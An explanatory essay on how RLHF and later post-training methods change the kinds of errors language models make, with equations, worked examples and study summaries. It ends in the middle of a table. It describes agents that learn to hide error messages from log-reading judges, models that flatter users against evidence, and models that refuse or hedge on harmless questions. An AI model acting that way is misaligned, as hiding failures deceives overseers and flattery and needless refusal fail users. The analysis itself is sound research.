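# Whether RLHF and related alignment methods change the kinds of errors language models make

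## How RLHF works and what a kind of error is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way. Researchers usually judge such training by how often the model errs afterwards, but that doesn't show whether the remaining errors are of a different kind.

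Suppose two models each answer 100 factual questions and get 20 wrong. When asked when a certain bridge opened, one replies "I think 1894, but I am not sure", and most of its wrong answers carry a similar warning. The other replies that the bridge opened on 3 May 1894 and names the mayor who cut the ribbon, but both the date and the mayor are made up. A benchmark that counts right answers gives each model 80. The first model is much more useful to someone who has to act on the answers, because its warnings help them tell which ones to look up.

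A model's warnings that it may be wrong are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Researchers therefore also measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a training procedure made a hesitant model sound assured without changing its answers, its error rate would stay the same.

### Where RLHF sits in alignment research

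Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Language models first go through pretraining, a long stage in which a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The resulting network is called a base model. Lambert notes that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might extend the pattern, continuing with the capital of Germany and then the capital of Italy. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because pretraining optimizes for the statistics of text while the user wants a task done.

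Developers respond with post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers, and nobody has to spell out what makes them good. RLHF instead uses people's judgments to estimate the goal behind them as a numerical score, then trains the model to increase that score. This is useful because many goals, such as humour (the example in *RLHF Deciphered*), are hard to capture in a written scoring rule, yet people can readily say which of two jokes is funnier.

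*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why even a well-informed model needs this kind of steering. If half the public holds some misconception, a good model should contain that fact but should not assert the misconception in half of its answers. On this account, post-training selects from what the base model can already produce, including mistakes. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, and thinks it fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. The distinction matters because training that only selects can make some of the base model's errors more common and others rarer, whereas training that builds new behaviour might introduce new ones.

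RLHF shapes behaviour through feedback, so it can correct errors only about as well as evaluators can detect them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class the difficulty of judging hard answers as a problem that would need another method, rather than one that better practice could fix. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and another in which people overlooked security holes that a coding assistant had introduced. Supervising systems on work that people cannot easily check is called scalable oversight, and it remains an open problem. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning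 superhuman systems, but concede that their own work does not address the problems that arise only with such systems.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They accept that feedback training has improved language models but deny that it can make them safe, since safety also depends on who uses a system, where, and under what institutions. Studying error types doesn't require settling that dispute, but calling a model "aligned" usually refers to the training it went through and guarantees little about the result.

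### The procedure, step by step

The standard example is still InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers, which produced a model that at least tried to do what users asked.

For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler to save money. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. It also told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Instructions like these determine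 which mistakes lower an answer's rank.

The reward model learns from the pairs. It is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

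This is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. For every pair the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

so a reward model that puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13, and one that puts it 2 points behind incurs 2.13. Minimizing the average loss drags the scores into the labelers' order. The result is an imperfect copy of their taste. In a test on labelers whose choices had not gone into its training, the InstructGPT reward model picked the answer they preferred about 70% of the time.

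That loss has no term for whether an answer is true. If both sampled answers to the bridge question are wrong, the labeler still ranks one above the other, and the reward model learns from that ranking exactly as it would if the higher-ranked answer were right. If labelers tend to prefer confident inventions to hesitant guesses, or the reverse, the scores will come to reflect that preference. Training can therefore favor one kind of error over another without anyone having decided that it should.

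The last step is optimization. InstructGPT's developers took another 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score covers the answer as a whole. An answer with nine sound sentences and a fabricated tenth gets one number, and nothing in that number singles out the fabrication. Written out, the aim is

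$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π with the subscript "ref" the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting model's answer probabilities, and the constant β sets how heavy the cost is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a language model that strays too far ends up chasing meaningless scores; and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective also has an exact solution, which expresses the trained model's probabilities in terms of the starting model's.

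Developers rarely run these steps just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which teams update the preference data, reward models and safety policies. The effect of RLHF on a model is therefore the combined effect of however many rounds the developers ran, and the instructions to labelers may have changed between rounds.

### What later methods replaced

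AI feedback uses a model instead of people to compare responses. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained a harmless assistant with no human labels for harm, relying instead on a model's judgments under a short list of written principles. One of their stated aims was to eliminate evasive answers, so in this case at least, the developers set out to change the kind of failure the model produced. Another motive is cost. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking by a model costs about a tenth as much as ranking by people. They also point out that the judging model can hallucinate, or produce false statements, and that these errors then pass into the preference data.

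Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss has the same form as the reward-model loss above, but replaces the gap between the two scores. DPO measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and multiplies the difference by β. Training on this loss optimizes the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty. One practical difference is that ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas the RLHF loop keeps scoring answers that the model has just produced.

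Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the optimization step but changes the source of the reward. A program or an answer key checks the result, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on a labeler's preferences. In the basic version, all wrong answers receive the same reward. RLVR often uses group relative policy optimization, a variant of PPO. *WildTrace* (2026) explains that this method samples a group of answers to the same question and rates each one against the rest of the group.

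Released models generally mix these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert helped to build, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then a small run of RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a different order for its reasoning model R1. By Lambert's account, it started with more than 100,000 worked reasoning samples, ran RLVR until the scores levelled off, returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 filtered answers, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. In some 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialists for different domains, nine of them for the model Kimi K3, and then train one final model to learn all their skills. The makers of the leading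 closed models have not published full details of their training.

An "aligned model" has therefore rarely been trained with RLHF alone. If a released assistant makes more confident errors than its base model, the cause could be the example answers, the preference pairs, the checkable rewards, or some interaction of these. Separating these causes requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that few developers release them. It cites OLMo, another Allen Institute family, as an exception. OLMo's base model and its versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage are all public, in two sizes. Llama 3.1 and Instella offer something similar. Much of what outsiders can learn about individual stages depends on families like these, none of which is a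 frontier system.

### Error rate and error composition

The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. Error composition is the share of each kind among the errors. The two can move independently, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without ever declining, and sort its wrong answers into hesitant and assured ones. In this case training halves the error rate and leaves the composition alone:

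| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong, assured | 10 | 5 |
| Error rate | 40% | 20% |
| Assured errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 25% |

In the opposite case the rate stays where it was and the composition turns over:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 30 | 10 |
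| Wrong, assured | 10 | 30 |
| Error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Assured errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 75% |

Real training usually changes both, which can make the percentages misleading. Suppose the model again starts with 60 right answers, 30 hesitant errors and 10 assured ones, and the hesitant errors are mostly on easy questions. If training corrects 24 of the hesitant errors and changes nothing else, the model gets 84 right, with 6 hesitant errors and 10 assured ones. Assured errors rise from 25% to 62.5% of all errors because training corrected the easy errors first, but no question received a more assured wrong answer than before. A study that compared only the two percentages would report that training had made the model's errors more confident.

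The remedy is to follow the same questions from checkpoint to checkpoint. In this example, 16 questions are wrong both before and after, with 6 hesitant answers and 10 confident ones each time, so the persistent errors have not changed in kind. If five of the hesitant answers had become confident, it would be reasonable to attribute that change to the training. Questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong should be counted separately, because post-training does produce them. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and that mixing some pretraining text into the training reversed most of the decline. One sample per checkpoint is also not enough to show that an error persisted, since a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt.

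The InstructGPT results show how easily a fall in one kind of error can be mistaken for a change in the mix of errors. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. Fabrication became a smaller share of the remaining errors only if the other kinds fell proportionally less. Labelers also flagged other faults, from harmful advice to moral judgments, but most were too rare to reveal a significant difference between the models. As models improve, there are fewer errors to classify, so a study has to be larger to detect a shift among them.

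### The dimensions of kind

Errors differ in kind along at least seven dimensions, and a single answer can have a place on several of them.

A model that lacks the answer can give a wrong one or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Asked about the bridge, it gives a false year or none. Ouyang and colleagues found a shift towards abstention on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT tended more than GPT-3 to give true but uninformative answers. Abstention makes error rates harder to compare. A model with 55 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has an error rate of 15% over all questions and 21% over those it attempted, but it may have learned fewer of the answers than a model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right.

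Wrong answers can be confident or hesitant, as in the opening case. Confidence can mean the wording of the answer or the probability the model assigns to it, and these can differ. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe one model for which "I'm not sure" is the highly probable output, and another that divides its probability among several answers, all worded very confidently. Studies of confident errors mostly define confidence by probability and set a threshold for it.

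An answer can also be harmful, as when a model explains how to break into a neighbour's car, or over-cautious, as when it refuses to say how to kill a Linux process (to stop a running program). Hedging is similar to refusal but milder. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused this habit by instructing labelers to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then picked up. The example is hand-picked and the explanation is a guess, but it is an early suggestion from the model's developers that feedback can change the form a failure takes.

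One kind of error is sycophancy, in which the model gives way to the user or takes the user's side against the evidence or its own earlier answer. For example, a model says that seven times eight is 56, then apologizes and agrees when a student insists it is 54. Accepting a false premise is a similar error. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered the theories of "some experts". Casper and colleagues note that base models show sycophancy too, and that it remains unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

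Errors can be easy or hard to notice. Most readers will notice if a summary gets a report's title wrong, but possibly none will notice if the summary's fourth paragraph reverses a finding. How noticeable an error is depends as much on the reader as on the text, so measuring it takes experiments with people.

Some errors are human-like and others are strange. Many people wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but hardly anyone would answer the cannonball question as GPT-3 did, by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose training models to make more human-like mistakes because people have long practice in guarding against them.

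Last, errors can be random or systematic. If a model is asked the bridge question ten times and gives ten different wrong years, the error is probably random, whereas the same wrong year every time is probably a systematic error. Error incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that is random. Evaluators can't distinguish the two kinds of error if they ask each question only once. The two call for different precautions, because repeating a question exposes random errors but not systematic ones.

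## What the training objective predicts

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. In the exact solution to this trade-off, training changes the mix of errors if and only if the reward model scores some kinds of wrong answer higher than others. Real training runs don't reach the exact solution, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

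### Solving for the best model

Take a single prompt. The KL divergence is an average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the trained model gives, and the expected reward is an average over the same answers, so the two parts of the objective combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into a minimization. The reward term then becomes r/β, which is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the fraction:

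$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that and adds a term −log Z(x) that training cannot influence. What remains is the KL divergence between the trained model and the corrected denominator. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best model is the one that matches:

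$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Now compare two answers, *i* and *j*, to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels, leaving the ratio of their probabilities, or odds:

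$$\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi^*(j)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)} \times e^{(r_i - r_j)/\beta}$$

The same equation holds for two types of error if all answers of a type earn the same reward. If the two types earn equal rewards, the factor is exp(0), or 1, and their relative odds don't change. Training still lowers the error rate if right answers earn more, but it reduces every type of error by the same proportion. If the rewards differ, the mix of errors has to change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best model unchanged, so only the difference in reward matters.

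Basic RLVR gives every wrong answer the same reward, so it should not change the mix of wrong answers on any one question. The mix over a whole test can still shift, because the same rewards remove a larger share of the errors on easy questions than on hard ones. With a reward of 1 for right answers, −1 for wrong answers and β at 0.5, a 20% error rate falls by a factor of about 44, while an 80% error rate falls by a factor of only about 12.

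### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives a plausible wrong answer 20% of the time and an absurd one 15% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. β is 0.5. In one version, the judges miss most plausible errors, so the reward model scores these at 0.8, close to the 1 it gives right answers. In the other, the judges catch them, so the reward model scores them at −1, the same as absurd errors.

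| | Start | Reward if judges miss plausible errors | After training | Reward if judges catch them | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 1 | 80.3% | 1 | 97.3% |
| Plausibly wrong | 20% | 0.8 | 17.9% | −1 | 0.6% |
| Absurdly wrong | 15% | −1 | 0.4% | −1 | 0.4% |
| Abstains | 5% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Error rate | 35% | | 18.3% | | 1.0% |
| Plausible share of errors | 57% | | 98% | | 57% |

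The first result for plausible errors is 0.20 × 4.95 divided by 5.52, where 4.95 is exp(0.8/0.5) and 5.52 is the sum of the four such products.

When the judges miss plausible errors, training nearly halves the error rate, and almost all the remaining errors are plausible. When the judges catch them, training removes nearly all errors, and the plausible share of those left stays at 57%. The two versions use the same starting model, algorithm and penalty, and differ only in the score for plausible errors.

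Plausible errors became slightly rarer, falling from 20% of answers to 17.9%, while absurd errors nearly disappeared, so the 98% does not show that training taught this model to make plausible errors. A type of answer becomes more common in absolute terms only if exp(r/β) exceeds Z, which here requires a reward above about 0.85. If the judges had been unable to tell plausible errors from right answers at all, both would have scored 1, and plausible errors would have risen to 24.6% of answers. Training also favors plausible guesses over abstention, because a plausible guess receives four times the reward of an admission of ignorance, though developers can choose rewards that reverse this.

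When judges miss plausible errors, a lighter penalty allows harder optimization, which lowers the error rate but makes plausible errors a larger share of those that remain. With β at 2, the error rate is 27%, and 77% of errors are plausible. With β at 0.1, the error rate is 4.3%, and virtually all errors are plausible. The rate falls this far only if judges favor right answers at least slightly over plausible errors. If they can't tell the two apart, the odds of a right answer over a plausible error stay at three to one, and no amount of optimization gets the error rate below 25%.

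A light penalty should also make errors more repetitive. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two wrong years for a bridge's opening, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, training shifts the odds from even to 148 to one in favor of the higher-scoring year, so an error that used to vary between attempts becomes systematic. Korbak and colleagues add that without the KL penalty, the model would collapse onto a single answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

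### Judges who prefer agreement

The worked example assumes that the reward model overrates one type of error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when flawed judgments would produce such a reward model. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and measure sycophancy as the probability that the answer endorses the false belief rather than corrects it. They assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and training that reaches the optimum.

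Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let *m* be the average of exp(r/β) over a group of its answers, either those that agree or those that correct. The change in sycophancy is then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree with the user than for those that don't. The factor p(1−p) is close to zero if the starting model hardly ever agrees, so training then has little sycophancy to amplify.

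Unlike the odds equation above, this result also applies when answers of the same type earn different rewards. Because of the exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many mediocre ones. Agreeing answers could therefore score worse on average and still become more common, if the best of them score high enough. Under a heavy penalty this effect fades, and the average reward determines whether a type becomes more or less common.

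Any gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from labelers' choices in pairs that contain one of each. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of labelers preferring them in such pairs is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still fail this condition. Suppose labelers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but the correction in the tenth pair is so good that they prefer it 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.09, so correcting answers earn the higher average reward. A few excellent corrections in the preference data might therefore offset a good deal of mild flattery.

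Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers lean towards agreement because agreeing answers can feel more supportive and because some labelers share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

The researchers tested whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model answer each prompt several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Selecting answers this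 way doesn't train the model, but it applies a similar pressure. A model trained with PPO in the same comparison was more sycophantic than the supervised model, as the theory predicts.

If a reward model scores correcting the user higher on most prompts and agreeing higher on the rest, training should make sycophancy rarer on most prompts and more common on the others. The remaining sycophantic errors would then be concentrated on the questions where judges are most easily pleased by a false answer. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the increase, subtracting β log(m_agree/m_correct) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that quantity is positive. Training with this change would require a reliable way to detect agreement, and they leave the experiment to others.

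### Judges who see only part of the work

The labelers in that account see the whole answer and sometimes prefer the wrong one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who want the right thing but cannot see everything the model did. The model is an agent working in a computer's terminal, and the judges read only a log. The judge forms a belief about what happened and prefers, with some randomness, whichever log suggests the better outcome. RLHF treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a log determined entirely by what happened. It also leaves out the KL penalty, so it describes the direction of training but not how far a given run will go.

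Under these assumptions RLHF finds the behavior that looks best to the judge. The value a judge sees in a behavior is

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

where the last two terms are averages over what the agent does. Suppose the best-looking behavior is not truly the best, and the truly best one does not look best. Compared with the truly best behavior, the one that RLHF finds has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore make the judge overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first of these outcomes deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and the proof that at least one must occur is their main result.

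Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has to install software and can redirect error messages away from the log. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful installation is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and an attempt succeeds half the time. Skipping is the best choice, since an attempt is worth −2 on average. But an empty log could mean either a skipped installation or a hidden failure. A trusting judge who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values an empty log at −0.5. To this judge, skipping looks worth −0.5, an open attempt −2, and an attempt with hidden errors 0.25. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to attempt the installation and hide any failure.

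A judge's suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the judge finds tiresome to read. If the judge suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the long log. This is called overjustification, where the agent does the work but wastes the judge's time proving it. Lang and colleagues trained agents in small simulations of both examples. The point at which hiding errors stopped benefiting the agent matched their calculation exactly, and the predictions for the logging example failed in only four of the settings they tried.

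The result is about how much judges misestimate and does not count errors by type. But it implies fairly directly that if two failures do equal damage and only one appears in the log, training favors the hidden one. The paper shows that DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same preferences.

The two accounts imply different remedies. More information would help a judge who cannot see the work, but not one who reads a flattering answer in full and likes it. Even for a judge with a partial view, the remedy has limits. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct description of what the judge could see and believed, it found the best behavior in three of four test cases. It failed in the fourth, which involved hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide failures, so no number of comparisons can reveal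 how the judge would value each outcome.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways training can go wrong. The reward may define a bad target, or the algorithm may miss the target. Everything above concerns the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives reason to doubt that algorithms reach it. It reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance, and it treats the exact solution as only suggestive of what happens in practice. If so, the β a developer chooses may poorly predict how far the odds between errors will move.

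Two algorithms that use the same reward can also leave a model making different errors. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using a task where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbols and the rules for rewriting them, then trained it to reduce a string to a single target symbol. The only reward was 1 for a correctly formatted attempt that reached the target and 0 otherwise. They trained one copy with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, and another with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy trained with rejection fine-tuning kept making many invalid rewrites, while reinforcement learning suppressed them.

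Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect errors differently because they treat failed attempts differently. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and nine failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the one with the invalid step. Reinforcement learning uses both groups, and because the step appears in 75% of failures but only 25% of successes, training makes it less likely. The reward does not score the validity of individual steps, so knowing the reward alone is not enough to predict how common invalid steps will be after training.

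DPO can also go wrong because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected answer's falling faster. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to answers that aren't in the preference data, which could include errors no labeler ever saw. Lambert adds that nobody knows the exact effect of this in practice.

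The *r* in the formula is the reward model's score, which can differ from what the judges think, and the exponential magnifies its mistakes. In the worked example where judges miss plausible errors, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one absurd answer in a hundred a score of 3, with the rest still at −1. Absurd errors then make up 10% of all answers after training instead of 0.4%, and nearly all of them are the kind that the reward model overrates, even though the judges would have rejected them. A flawed reward model can therefore make errors more bizarre, even though flawed judges make them more plausible, so the theory doesn't predict a direction until someone has measured the scores.

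I think the most serious gap is that the formula treats each prompt on its own.

A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects its answers to others. Lambert regards this as a strength of RLHF, which he says generalizes across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning. But errors may generalize too. If labelers reward a confident tone on questions where the model is right, the model could adopt that tone on questions where it is wrong, even if no labeler rewarded a confident error. The formula cannot predict this because it leaves out how rewards on one prompt affect answers to another.

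### The objection that post-training only surfaces errors

Reweighting multiplies the probability of each output by some factor, so it cannot produce an error that has zero probability under the starting model. Supporters of the elicitation view could therefore object that RLHF changes only which errors users see, not the kinds of errors models make.

The view that RLHF mainly reweights what a model can already do has support beyond the formula. One version of it, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also support this view. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers per question before and after training, and found that more questions lost a verified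 correct solution than gained one. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods mostly amplify lines of reasoning that were already dominant early in training. If RLVR, which is meant to build new skills, mainly reweights old ones, then RLHF with a KL penalty seems unlikely to create new mistakes.

Even if all of that is true, the mix of errors can still change greatly. In the worked example, the plausible share rose from 57% to 98% without any new type of error. Rare errors can increase even more. An error that makes up 1% of a model's mistakes, and whose reward is 3 points higher than the rest, ends up as 80% of them at β = 0.5. Someone who uses only the finished model might not be able to tell such an error from a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*,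 point out that such changes can look sudden, since a rare behavior overtakes a common one only once its advantage in reward outweighs its disadvantage in starting probability.

The premise is also weaker than it seems. A language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so "never" is too strict a test. Li and Liu propose testing instead for what a model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. By that standard, training sometimes does add new outputs. In the symbol-rewriting experiment, the pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning reliably solved such problems within 16. It had learned to combine several permitted steps into one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained a 4-billion-parameter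 language model to simplify logic circuits, and these carried over to a type of problem that training had never required. Both results concern correct solutions under a checkable reward, so they show that training can expand what a model can practically produce, but not that RLHF creates new errors.

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's errors in a simpler way. Li and Liu note that examples from a stronger model can pass on behavior that the base model would rarely or never produce, presumably including the stronger model's mistakes. Sycophancy may have a mixed origin. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but that giving way to a user's objection was largely absent until post-training.

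Researchers can check whether reweighting is enough to explain a particular error by sampling the starting model many times and counting how often the error appears. If it appears once in a thousand samples, then at β = 0.5 it needs a reward about 3.5 points higher than the other answers to make up half of the trained model's answers. If it appears once in a million, it needs about 6.9 points. If the error is common after training but the reward model's scores don't differ by that much, something other than reweighting on that prompt must have made it common.

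## Training experiments with a separate reward for each type of error

If the mix of errors depends on differences in reward, developers who score each type of error separately should be able to choose which errors remain. Researchers have tried this several times since 2023, but only the earliest attempt used RLHF. The later ones took their rewards from AI judges, written policies or automatic tests, so they show how reinforcement learning affects errors, but not how human feedback does.

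### Three types of error, three reward models

A labeler's preference for one long answer over another doesn't show which faults the labeler minded. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore had labelers mark the faults in each answer. In their main task, a model received an ambiguous factual question and passages containing the relevant facts, and had to write a short paragraph answering it. The model was T5-large, which they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 example answers.

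Labelers marked three types of error, each at a different scale. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text clause by clause, and facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support sentence by sentence. They judged missing information over the whole answer. A separate reward model then learned to detect each type. The relevance model gives +1 to a clause it considers clean and −1 to a faulty one, the factual model does the same for sentences, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score. Training maximizes a weighted sum, minus the usual KL penalty:

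$$R = w_{\text{rel}} \sum_{\text{clauses}} r_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{fact}} \sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{fact}} + w_{\text{comp}}\, r_{\text{comp}}$$

The default reward weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The same group of labelers also ranked pairs of answers, as is standard, and Wu and colleagues trained a second model on those preferences for comparison.

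Labelers then marked the errors in the trained models' answers to 200 test questions. Ordinary preference RLHF had greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the starting model. On the full test set, automatic scoring flagged factual errors in 21.9% of sentences after preference RLHF, down from 25.1%, and irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in 51.8% of clauses, up from 48.7%. Training with separate rewards instead lowered the factual error rate to 18.4% and left the other rate at 48.7%.

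In this experiment, RLHF changed the kinds of errors the model made, and padding became more common in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues did not establish why. Completeness scores also rose, so one plausible reason is that people comparing whole answers tolerate padding when the facts are right and nothing is missing.

The advantage of separate rewards over ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret, because the separate rewards are also given after each clause or sentence, which helps identify where an error occurred. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to avoid only one type of error, toxic text. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole output lowered the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Rewarding shorter pieces of text can therefore help even when the rewards are not separated by error type.

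### Changing one weight

A cleaner test keeps the method fixed and changes only the weight on relevance. Wu and colleagues trained the model with three settings:

| Relevance weight | Clauses with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
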